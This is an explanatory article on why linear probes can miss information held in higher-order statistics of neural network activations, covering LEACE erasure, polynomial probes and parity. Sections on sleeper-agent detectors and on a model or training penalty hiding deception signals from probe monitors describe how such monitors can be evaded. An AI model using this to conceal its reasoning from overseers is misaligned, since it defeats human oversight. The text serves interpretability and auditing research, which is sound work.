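# Can neural networks hold information in higher-order statistics that linear probes cannot see?

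## What a probe measures, and what it means for information to be hidden

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. In a language model, each layer produces one activation for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and an activation can contain thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what the numbers in an activation mean or how they are organized.

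To find out what information a network's activations carry, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a property of interest from an activation. They freeze the network, run many inputs through it, record the activations at one layer and label each with the property, such as noun or verb, true or false statement, or honest or deceptive answer. They fit the probe on part of the labelled data, the training set, and test it on the rest, the test set. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at a layer without altering the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 94% of images at an early block of layers and 31% at the last block.

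A safety auditor might also want to use a probe to check whether a model's activations indicate a lie or a backdoor. A negative result would not rule either out, because a linear probe, the most common kind, can perform at chance even when the activations fully encode the property.

### Two clouds of points

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, so each activation is a point on a plane. A point is red if the property holds for its input and blue if it does not. The red points scatter around (2, 0) and the blue points around (−2, 0), both in a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The centre of each cloud is its class mean. Its class covariance is a matrix that describes the cloud's size and shape by giving the variance along each axis and how the two coordinates vary together. The norm of a point is its distance from the origin.

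A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. For points on a plane, this amounts to drawing a straight line and scoring each point by how far it lies to one side. Such scores are commonly measured by the AUC, the probability that a random red point scores higher than a random blue one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the horizontal coordinate alone gives an AUC of about 0.998.

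If both clouds are now centered at the origin and the red one is widened to a standard deviation of 3, the blue points form a tight cluster inside a wider red one. The class means coincide, and the covariances differ by a factor of nine. For any line, the red and blue scores are spread symmetrically around the same value, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Scoring the points by their norm instead gives an AUC of 0.9. A property whose classes have equal means but different covariances is called a second-order feature.

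### Why the default probe is linear

One reason to use linear probes is that they are easy to train. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier with the standard loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Another is trust in a positive result. A powerful enough classifier might work the property out for itself, in which case its success is a fact about the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the danger by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word occurs. Only a probe that memorises the list can predict such tags. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra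 power bought a tenth of a point on the real task and a great deal of memorising. (The linear probe's 71.2% is hardly innocent either.)

The remaining reason for using linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores a property as a direction in the space of activations. The activation is then roughly a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of one property in the current input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave three reasons to expect this. A neuron that matches a template responds more strongly the better the match. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, which it cannot do with a nonlinear code. Directions may also let a network generalise to combinations of properties it has not seen. They granted that networks could use nonlinear codes,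 given several layers to read them back, but thought such codes generally inefficient.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that directions describe some concepts well. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and call the hypothesis a useful approximation. Some of that support is biased, though, because it comes from the successes of linear probes across many models and concepts, which don't show how many properties linear probes miss.

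In an example from the same survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. They averaged the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, and scored new inputs by their projection onto it. The detector's AUC was above 0.99. If the two averages had been equal, their difference would have been the zero vector and every input would have scored the same.

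### Three claims inside "the model represents X"

**X is recoverable.** Some procedure, however elaborate, could infer X from the activation. The standard measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from knowing the activation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that probing should estimate this quantity, so researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, simple or not. They also showed that if no two sentences produce identical activations, which is nearly certain, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that if each sentence is assigned a unique integer, that integer has the same mutual information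 with every property as the network's activation does. Since recoverability in this sense is seldom in doubt, showing that X is recoverable tells us little.

**X is readable by a stated probe family.** A probe family is the set of functions a probe may be chosen from, such as all linear functions or all quadratic ones. Whether X is readable always depends on the family. In the second picture above, colour can be read with a circle but not with a line.

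**The network uses X** if its output depends on X. No probe can establish this because, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, probing no longer involves the original task once the researcher has extracted the activations. Evidence of use comes from intervention, which means changing the activation and observing the output.

How well a probe recovers information does not reliably show whether the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials on which a model gave the wrong answer, and in one setting a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, also found the reverse. Swapping certain middle-layer activations between images flipped the predicted count, even though probes on those activations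 recovered little about it. The activations could hold count information that the probes missed, but the study also raises the possibility that they may pass on intermediate signals rather than the count itself.

Philosophers who study representation tend to require more than that information be readable from an activation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks that the activation carry the information, that the system use it for its task, and that the activation be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also asks that the system be able to exploit the information, and gives the example of a street map that someone can only use to soak up spilled milk, even though it still carries the layout of the city. On either account, probing addresses only whether the activation carries the information,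 and the other conditions have to be tested by experiment.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned readability into a quantity, which they call predictive V-information. Let V be the family of permitted predictors, X the activation and Y the property. A predictor f looks at x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value of Y, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the activation is the lowest average loss that any member of the family achieves:

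H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[X](Y) ]

Write H_V(Y | ∅) for the same quantity when the predictor sees nothing and can only make the best constant guess. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

It is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, it equals mutual information.

Mutual information and usable information can differ even when the activation is a single number h. Suppose half of all inputs have the property. For those inputs, h is −1 or +1 with equal odds, and for the rest, h is 0. Since h determines the property exactly, the mutual information is one bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no property. Now let V be the logistic linear probes, which assign the property a probability of σ(wh + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A positive weight w raises the probability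 at +1 and lowers it at −1, although the property holds at both. Because the loss is convex, it rises at −1 by at least as much as it falls at +1. A negative weight only swaps the two cases. The best probe therefore has w = 0 and b = 0, which gives every input a probability of one half and a loss of one bit. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The zero depends on the loss as well as on the family of probes. A cut-off at h = 0.5 would still classify three quarters of the inputs correctly, since it gets the positives at +1 and all the negatives right. But no linear probe can beat the best constant guess on a convex loss, a condition known as linear guardedness.

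If the probe is given |h| instead of h, the usable information rises to the full bit. The network can also compute |h| by adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, with one fed h and the other −h. The next layer can therefore use a property that no linear probe on this layer can detect.

Computation has created usable information here, although it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. A message and its ciphertext carry the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader of ordinary language gets almost nothing from the ciphertext until someone decrypts it. In Hewitt and colleagues' account, training a probe is a search for the best f in V, the probe's loss on the test set estimates H_V(Y | X), and choosing V amounts to a hypothesis about how the information is encoded.

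### Three senses of "hide"

Information is hidden if it is recoverable but a stated family of probes cannot read it. The word also suggests that someone or something hid the information, and that sense needs to be kept separate.

Ordinary training can produce a hidden code as a by-product. The usual classifier loss acts on the network's output, and Alain and Bengio observe that it pushes only the last layer towards linear separability, so any separability in the middle layers is incidental. Training doesn't guarantee that a property will be linearly separable there if the output needs it only indirectly, or if a later layer can extract it nonlinearly.

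Information can also become hidden because of a penalty in training. Suppose a developer adds a term to the training loss that rises whenever a linear probe succeeds, perhaps to remove gender from a hiring model or to remove a signal of deception that a monitor picked up. Training could lower this term by deleting the property, or by shifting the two classes' clouds of activations until their means coincide. If the rest of the task still depends on the property, shifting the clouds raises the task loss less than deleting it. This can happen without anyone planning it, including the model, because the optimiser follows the slope of the loss.

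A much stronger claim is that the model hides a property from the probe on purpose, because doing so serves some end such as escaping correction. The model would need information about the monitor, some control over its own activations, and a goal that concealment advances. Hiding that arises as a by-product or in response to a penalty requires no such intention. These cases can't be distinguished by the shape of the code, since two clouds of activations with a common centre look the same however they arose. Evidence of purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as the training history or a code that changes with what the model has learned about being monitored.

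### What a failed probe leaves open

Belinkov quotes early probing studies that took low probe accuracy as a sign that the network does not encode the property. This inference has become less common, at least in careful work. Barez and colleagues list it among the inappropriate uses of probes. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which measures how well linear probes identify the letters of a word, warns that a probe's failure at one position does not rule out the information being present at other positions or in nonlinear form.

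The reason is an inequality that Pimentel and colleagues derive. A probe's expected loss on new data can never fall below the uncertainty that truly remains once the activation is known. It follows that

mutual information ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's expected loss),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation. For an evenly split yes-or-no property, H(Y) is one bit. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits therefore proves that the activation carries at least 0.7 bits about the property, apart from sampling error in the test set. A probe with a loss of one bit proves that it carries at least zero, which is true of any activation and any property. No probe, however poor its result, sets a ceiling.

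A successful probe shows that the representation contains information that predicts the property, though the probe may be relying on something correlated with it, as word frequency is with part of speech. If the probe fails, we learn only that this family of probes, trained on this much data, did not find the property, and what an auditor can conclude from that depends on the family.

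## Why equal class means blind a linear probe

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that if every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. They also proved the converse for the loss that researchers normally use. A linear probe trained in the standard way can therefore beat the best constant guess if and only if the class means differ, and other differences between the classes are not enough.

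### The proof in four steps

A linear predictor turns an activation x into a list of scores, b + Wx, one for each class, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. A loss L(scores, z) measures how badly the scores fit the true class z. The loss is convex if its value at the average of two lists of scores is never more than the average of their two losses. Jensen's inequality extends this to any distribution of scores, so the loss at the average score is at most the average loss. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex.

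1. Group the inputs by class. The expected loss is the sum, over the classes, of P(z) × E[L(b + Wx, z) | z].
2. Within one class, z is fixed, so Jensen's inequality applies. Replacing every input's score by the average score for its class cannot raise the loss.
3. Because the predictor is linear, the average score is the score of the average activation, b + Wμ_z, where μ_z is the class mean.
4. If every class has the same mean μ, every input now has the same score, b + Wμ. This is a constant guess, so the original predictor did no better than some constant, and no better than the best one.

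The example with h = ±1 in the previous section is a special case of the theorem. The proof needs the probe to be linear only at step 3. That step fails for a probe that can use x², because the average of x² is generally not the square of the average. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial probes by requiring higher moments to match as well.

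### The converse, and a loss for which it fails

The converse is easiest to see with two classes and a logistic probe. If a fraction π of the inputs is positive, the best constant guess is to give every input a probability of π. At that point all the weights are zero, and the slope of the expected log loss with respect to the weights is

−π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the positive and negative classes. If the means differ, the slope is not zero, and a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and on a convex loss a point with zero slope is a global minimum.

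Belrose and colleagues prove the converse for any number of classes, provided the loss meets two conditions. First, its partial derivatives must be bounded. Second, for inputs outside class i, the derivative with respect to the score for class i must never be zero and must not depend on which other class the input belongs to. Cross-entropy, the log loss for several classes, meets both conditions.

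With hinge loss, the converse can fail, because the best linear predictor can be constant even when the class means differ. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to the negative class and the rest to the positive class. Values in both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, but the mean is 0 for the negative class and 0.5 for the positive class. The linear predictor with the lowest hinge loss is then the constant −1. A support vector machine trained on these data would give a constant, while logistic regression would find a weak signal.

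The class means are equal exactly when no coordinate of the activation has any covariance with the class labels. Equivalently, every linear score has the same average in every class.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Belrose and colleagues were after a method of concept erasure, which means editing activations so that a stated family of predictors can no longer predict a chosen property from them. For linear predictors, the theorem reduces this to making the class means equal. Anyone who knew the class of each input could do so by sliding each class's cloud of points to a common centre. But an eraser usually has to work on new inputs without labels, so LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) fits a single formula on labelled data and applies it to every activation:

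r(x) = x − S⁻¹PS(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix S "whitens" the data, transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. P then picks out the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the labels, which lies along a single direction when the property has two classes. S⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. If the data don't vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces S⁻¹. Of all the linear edits, with or without an added constant, that equalize the class means, this one has the smallest mean squared distance from the original activations.

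The whitening matters because coordinates can carry information about each other. In an example from the paper, the first coordinate and the label are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with equal odds. The second coordinate is the sum of the two. Only the second coordinate covaries with the label. Setting it to zero removes the label completely, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead sets it equal to the first coordinate, which also removes the label completely but with a mean squared change of 1.

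In a test on short biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To erase part of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects away the directions it finds, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, yet a linear probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

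Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at each layer in turn in several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the text-prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on linearly readable part-of-speech information, but the size of the effect depends on the erasure method. Another method, which also equalizes the class means but makes a larger edit, raised the loss to 3.24.

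That dependence disappears if someone retrains a linear classifier on the erased activations. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that projections that remove the same directions then lead to identical predictions, provided the training uses no regularization (a penalty on large weights). The choice of projection matters when the rest of the network stays frozen, and the smallest edit isn't necessarily the least harmful in that case. Their own eraser makes a somewhat larger edit to preserve the activation's covariance with a task label.

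If two classes already have the same mean, LEACE has nothing to remove and returns the activations unchanged.

### A narrow class and a wide class

Suppose two classes are the same size and each input is a single number x. In the narrow class, x follows N(0, 1), and in the wide class it follows N(0, 9), with a standard deviation of 3. Both means are zero, so the best logistic regression on x has zero weight, gives every input a probability of one half and has a loss of one bit. Its AUC is 0.5, and any nonzero weight would give the same AUC, because both classes are symmetric around zero, like the concentric clouds in the previous section.

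Squaring x lets a linear probe distinguish the classes with an AUC of about 0.795. This AUC is the probability that the square of a random wide value exceeds the square of a random narrow one. A wide value is three times a standard normal variable, and a narrow value is a standard normal variable, so the wide square is larger whenever the ratio of two independent standard normal variables lies between −3 and 3. The probability of this is (2/π) × arctan 3.

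The best classification rule assigns each value to the class with the higher density there. The two densities are equal where x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57, so the rule labels a value wide if |x| is above 1.57 and narrow otherwise. It gets 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide class right, for an accuracy of about 74%.

### Accuracy and AUC follow different rules

A linear classifier can't apply that rule because it can cut the line only once. If it predicts "wide" for x above 1.57 and "narrow" otherwise, it classifies 94% of the narrow class and 30% of the wide class correctly. Its accuracy is 62%, the best any single cut can achieve and well above the 50% of a constant guess.

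This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Every error counts the same however far the point lies from the cut, so Jensen's inequality does not apply. Log loss depends on that distance. A logistic probe with a weight of 1 and its cut at 1.57 gives a value at −4.5 about a 0.2% probability of being wide, so if the value is wide, the log loss is almost 9 bits. Such losses on the left more than cancel the gains on the right.

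The information is available if we apply the cut first and then work out the probabilities on each side. Of the points above 1.57, 84% are wide, compared with 43% of those below. Predicting these two probabilities lowers the loss to 0.92 bits, so a hard cut followed by a second, trivial linear probe recovers 0.08 bits that no single logistic probe can.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied such chains of classifiers. They proved that a two-way classifier can't leak a guarded property, but only for a modified family of predictors that round every probability to one of two fixed values. With more than two output classes, the property can leak completely. They used a linear eraser to remove gender from BERT representations of biographies, then trained classifiers to reveal it through their choice of output class. Using 4 to 8 classes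 was enough to recover gender perfectly. Because these classifiers were adversarial, the result doesn't show how much an ordinary profession classifier would reveal.

Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the opposite mismatch, in which a predictor has perfect accuracy but a loss close to that of guessing because it always gives the correct class a probability just above one half. Training would normally scale up such a probe's weights until the loss fell, but heavy regularization can prevent this. They therefore define guardedness separately for accuracy.

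An AUC of 0.5 can mislead too, because it averages over all cuts, while a monitor that must keep false alarms rare uses only high cuts. In the example, a cut at 2.33 raises a false alarm on 1% of the narrow class and catches 22% of the wide class, even though the AUC of x is exactly 0.5.

That 0.5 depends on the symmetry of the two classes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUC above 0.5 even when the class means are equal, because AUC depends on which of two inputs scores higher and not on by how much. Suppose the negatives all have x = 0, while 90% of the positives have x = 1 and 10% have x = −9. Both means are zero, but a random positive outranks a random negative 90% of the time, so x has an AUC of 0.9. Logistic regression still returns a constant, because the rare positives at −9 offset the common ones at +1.

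The table compares three pairs of classes of equal size and equal mean, including the one from the previous section.

| Positive class | Negative class | Usable information for a logistic probe | AUC of x | Accuracy of the best single cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 9) | N(0, 1) | 0 bits | 0.5 | 62% |
| −1 or +1, equal odds | always 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 75% |
| +1 (90%) or −9 (10%) | always 0 | 0 bits | 0.9 | 95% |

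All three properties are "invisible to linear probes" by log loss, but only the first two are by AUC, and none are by accuracy. The phrase therefore means little without stating the loss or metric and how the researcher chose the probe's weights and classification threshold.

### Means estimated from samples

The theorem is about exact means over a whole distribution. In a sample, two class means are practically never equal, and the consequences depend on where they were supposed to be equal.

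Even when the true class means are equal, the means in a training sample will differ slightly by chance. A probe fits that difference and does better than guessing on its training set, but the advantage generally disappears on new data when the classes are symmetric. When the classes are lopsided, like those in the last row of the table, the fitted weight is tiny and its sign is random. AUC depends on the weight's sign but not its size, so the AUC on new data is either 0.9 or 0.1.

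LEACE erasure makes the class means exactly equal on the data used to fit it, so a logistic probe trained and tested on those data must have an AUC of 0.5. He and colleagues confirmed this on photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image encoders, and the AUC was exactly 0.5 every time. This check can't fail, so it provides no evidence. On new photographs, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder.

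He and colleagues also estimate the gap that remains between the true class means after erasure. In whitened coordinates, the squared distance is roughly (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), where d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser, and p is the fraction of positives. It doesn't depend on the strength of the original signal, provided that signal was large compared with the sampling error. If the classes are normally distributed and the eraser was fitted on 10,000 balanced examples, a probe aligned with the true gap would have an AUC of about 0.65 with 768 dimensions and about 0.82 with 4,096. These figures are rough upper limits, because a real probe has to estimate the direction from its own data and will do worse.

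Researchers therefore allow some tolerance. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a network that classifies the sprays of particles produced in collisions, counts an erasure as complete if a linear probe on held-out data is at most two percentage points more accurate than chance. This rule is sensible, but it limits only that probe's accuracy, and a different metric could lead to a different conclusion.

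### Differences that cancel between subgroups

Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide unequal means within its parts. Suppose a coordinate is higher by 1 when a model lies about history and lower by 1 when it lies about chemistry. If the dataset has the same number of questions and the same number of lies on each subject, the two shifts cancel, and the honest and deceptive answers have the same mean. Adding the subject as an input to the linear probe doesn't help, because the probe still applies the same weight to the coordinate for both subjects. A separate probe for each subject would detect the difference.

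Erasure can force this situation. The covariance between an activation and a property is the sum of two parts, the average covariance within groups and a part due to differences between groups. LEACE sets the total to zero. If the property is more common in one group than in the other, and the groups still have different mean activations, the second part is nonzero, so the covariance within at least one group must be nonzero to cancel it. He et al. conclude that when a task label and a sensitive attribute are associated, no edit can make the attribute's class means equal both overall and within each task group without destroying the linear signal for the task.

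They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After LEACE, the best attack, which could be a small neural network, still predicted the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of 0.771, while logistic regression had 0.606. A custodian who checked only the whole dataset would have missed this leak, because the best attack there had an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 from knowing the diagnosis alone.

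Part of that 0.606 was sampling error. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same images they then attacked, so that the overall means were actually equal, logistic regression's score fell to 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among patients with one. The linear leak within groups is therefore real, but it was small in this case.

One remedy is to erase within groups. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, fit a separate LEACE eraser for each value of the task label, so the label, or a prediction of it, has to be available when the eraser runs. He et al. instead use a single formula that removes the differences within both groups at once. This also reduced task performance less than LEACE did. A linear probe for a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.907 on the original activations, 0.731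 after LEACE and 0.865 after the within-group version. However, the overall means are no longer equal, so a linear probe on the whole dataset can again predict the tube to the extent that the diagnosis predicts it.

A property that a linear probe can't read in pooled data may still be linearly readable within a subgroup, so an auditor has to probe each subgroup of interest separately. Estimated means are less reliable in smaller subgroups. Only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit the eraser showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and in that group logistic regression did better after the within-group eraser (0.651) than after ordinary LEACE (0.608).

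## Variance, length, XOR and parity: what each degree of probe can see

The proof that a linear probe needs unequal class means does not apply to a probe that can use x². How much more such a probe can detect depends on its degree, the largest number of coordinates it may multiply together.

### Moments and degree

A moment is the average of a product of coordinates. First-order moments are averages of single coordinates, which make up the mean. Second-order moments are averages of products of two coordinates, such as x₁² or x₁x₂. Third-order moments are averages of products of three, and so on. If two classes have the same mean, they have the same second-order moments exactly when they have the same covariance matrix.

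A polynomial probe of degree N computes a weighted sum of all products of up to N coordinates, plus a constant. With two coordinates and N = 2, its score is

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁² + w₄x₁x₂ + w₅x₂².

A quadratic probe on the activation (x₁, x₂) is a linear probe on the longer list (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²), so the theorem about class means applies to that list. The means of its entries are the moments of the original activation up to order 2.

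Quirke and Belrose prove the result for polynomial probes of every degree. If every moment up to order N is the same in all classes, no polynomial probe of degree N achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. Conversely, if no such probe improves on the best constant guess, all moments up to order N must be the same in all classes, provided the loss meets the same two conditions as in the linear case. Cross-entropy meets both. So with enough data, a quadratic probe trained with cross-entropy beats the best constant guess if and only if the class means or the class covariances differ.

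### Equal means, different covariances

Two classes with equal means can differ in covariance in several ways, and the simplest is overall length. Suppose the positives are the four points (±2, ±2) and the negatives are the four points (±1, ±1), with the points in each class equally likely. Both means are zero, but every positive has a squared norm of 8 and every negative has a squared norm of 2. The average squared norm of a class is the squared norm of its mean plus the trace of its covariance matrix (the sum of its variances). So when the means are equal, a difference in average squared norm is a difference in trace.

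Small differences in variance across many coordinates can make two classes easy to separate by length. Suppose an activation has 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero, and each has variance 1 in one class and 1.1 in the other. The square of a single coordinate separates the classes with an AUC of only about 0.515. The squared norm, which is the sum of all 1,000 squares, has an AUC of about 0.93.

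Variance can also differ along particular axes while the length stays the same. If the positives are (±2, ±1) and the negatives are (±1, ±2), every point in both classes has a squared norm of 5, so adding the norm to a linear probe doesn't help. The square of the first coordinate separates the classes, since it is 4 for the positives and 1 for the negatives.

In the third case, even the variances agree. Let a and b be two features that are each −1 or +1 with equal odds, and let the property hold when they are equal. The positives are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negatives are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem with the classes swapped, since XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, and every point has the same norm. Only the covariance between a and b differs, at +1 for the positives and −1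 for the negatives. A probe has to multiply a by b to detect this difference.

XOR and a difference in variance are the same thing viewed along different axes. If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the positives move to one axis, at distance √2 on either side of the origin, and the negatives move to the other. The classes now differ in variance along each axis, and the covariance between the axes is zero in both classes. For any two covariance matrices, some rotation leaves the classes differing only in their variances, because the difference between the matrices is symmetric and a rotation can make any symmetric matrix diagonal. Whether a second-order feature consists of variances or of an interaction between features therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

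The next layer of a network can make use of this. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, studied a noisy XOR task in which both coordinates have variance 0.3 in each class and their covariance is +0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. They call this "covariance coding", as opposed to "mean coding". They also worked out how a layer converts covariance into a mean. If a neuron receives an input z and outputs z + αz², its average output is

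μ + αμ² + α × (variance of z),

where μ is the average of z. A difference in the input's variance thus becomes a difference in the output's mean. In XOR the variances of a and b don't differ, so the network first has to combine them with its weights. A neuron that adds a and b receives an input with variance 4 in one class and 0 in the other, so its average output differs between the classes.

XOR is completely invisible to a linear probe only if both features are balanced. If a is +1 in 70% of inputs, the property agrees with the sign of b 70% of the time, so a linear probe can predict it from b with 70% accuracy. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes to predict the area of a rectangle from a 64-dimensional activation that encoded its width and height. Area is a product, so predicting it exactly takes degree 2. A quadratic probe explained essentially all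 of the variance in area, but a linear probe explained 85%, because width and height ranged from 0 to 1 and increasing either usually increases the area. If they had ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, their product would have had no covariance with either, and a linear probe would have explained nothing.

### Parity

Three features are enough to defeat every quadratic probe. Let a, b and c each be −1 or +1 with equal odds, and let the property hold when their product is +1. The positives are

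(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1),

and the negatives are the same points with all signs reversed. In both classes, each coordinate averages 0, each square is 1, and each product of two coordinates averages 0. All moments up to order 2 therefore agree, and no quadratic probe can beat the best constant guess on a convex loss. The product abc is +1 for every positive and −1 for every negative, so a probe of degree 3 separates them perfectly.

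This property is called parity because it depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Any two of the three features behave like independent coin flips in both classes, so detecting the parity requires all three. Likewise, with k features, any k − 1 of them carry no information about the parity, so a polynomial probe needs degree k.

The table shows which probes can beat the best constant guess on log loss for each pair of classes.

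| Positive class | Negative class | Linear | Linear, plus squared norm | Linear, plus the square of each coordinate | Full quadratic | Full cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±2, ±2) | (±1, ±1) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (±2, ±1) | (±1, ±2) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a = b | a ≠ b | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| abc = 1 | abc = −1 | no | no | no | no | yes |

Detecting some differences in length also takes more than a quadratic probe. Suppose x is always −1 or +1 in one class, while in the other it is 0 half the time and otherwise −√2 or +√2 with equal odds. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, so even a cubic probe fails. The fourth moments differ, at 1 and 2. The average of |x| also differs, at 1 and about 0.71, so a linear probe can detect the difference if it is also given the norm itself, rather than its square. A full quadratic probe does not include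 the norm because the norm is not a polynomial.

Fischer and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional task in which both classes have the same mean and covariance and differ only in their third-order statistics. Neural networks trained on samples from this task classified about 96% of test points correctly. When Fischer and colleagues trained a network using only each class's mean and covariance, which are all that a quadratic probe measures, it stayed at chance. Adding the third-order statistics brought its accuracy close to that of the networks trained on samples.

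Lee and Kondor tested the hierarchy of degrees on synthetic data. In their XOR test, they embedded a and b in 64 dimensions with a random injective affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Over five random seeds, linear probes averaged 0.501 in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes), and full quadratic probes averaged 1.000.

Lee and Kondor also placed 2N points evenly around a circle and labelled them alternately positive and negative, a task they call circular N-parity. For N = 2, this is XOR rotated by 45 degrees. For N = 3, the classes form two triangles pointing in opposite directions, with the same mean and covariance. The label of a point at angle θ is the sign of cos(Nθ), which on the circle is a polynomial of degree N in the two coordinates, such as x³ − 3xy² for N = 3. The two classes have the same moments below order N. For every N from 2 to 8, they found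 that probes of degree N − 1 performed at chance, while probes of degree N classified 98.5% to 99.5% of held-out points correctly. They also recovered the expected degrees for XOR and three-bit parity from features read out of two small language models.

More data would not have helped the probes of degree N − 1. To classify all 2N points correctly, the boundary would have to cross the circle 2N times, and a curve of degree N − 1 that doesn't contain the circle crosses it at most 2N − 2 times. As with linear probes, hand-chosen weights could still beat chance by getting all but one of the 2N points right, which for XOR means three out of four. But the trained probes scored at chance, as we should expect with a convex loss.

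### Which probes survive a change of coordinates?

A probe that uses the square of each coordinate but no pairwise products fails on XOR in the original coordinates and succeeds after a 45-degree rotation. The rotation doesn't change the information in the activations. If a network's coordinates are arbitrary, a null result from such a probe might therefore only reflect the choice of axes.

Lee and Kondor argue that the coordinates are arbitrary at a language model's final layer. The model computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying its last activation h by a matrix and adding a constant for each token. If we rotate, stretch or shift the activations, we can adjust the matrix and constants so that every score stays the same. Lee and Kondor also prove the converse, that if two models have final activations of the same dimension and give identical scores on every input, an invertible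 affine map takes one model's final activations to the other's. The proof treats the scores as linear equations and solves them for the activation, which requires the activations and token weights to vary enough for the solution to be unique.

They therefore ask that a probe family be closed under affine changes of coordinates, meaning that if f(x) is in the family, so is f(Mx + t) for every invertible matrix M and shift t. A property is then readable either in all such coordinate systems or in none. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, so every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. By their theorem, a family that meets both requirements must consist of all polynomials up to some degree, unless it contains only the zero function.

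The main idea is easiest to follow with one coordinate.

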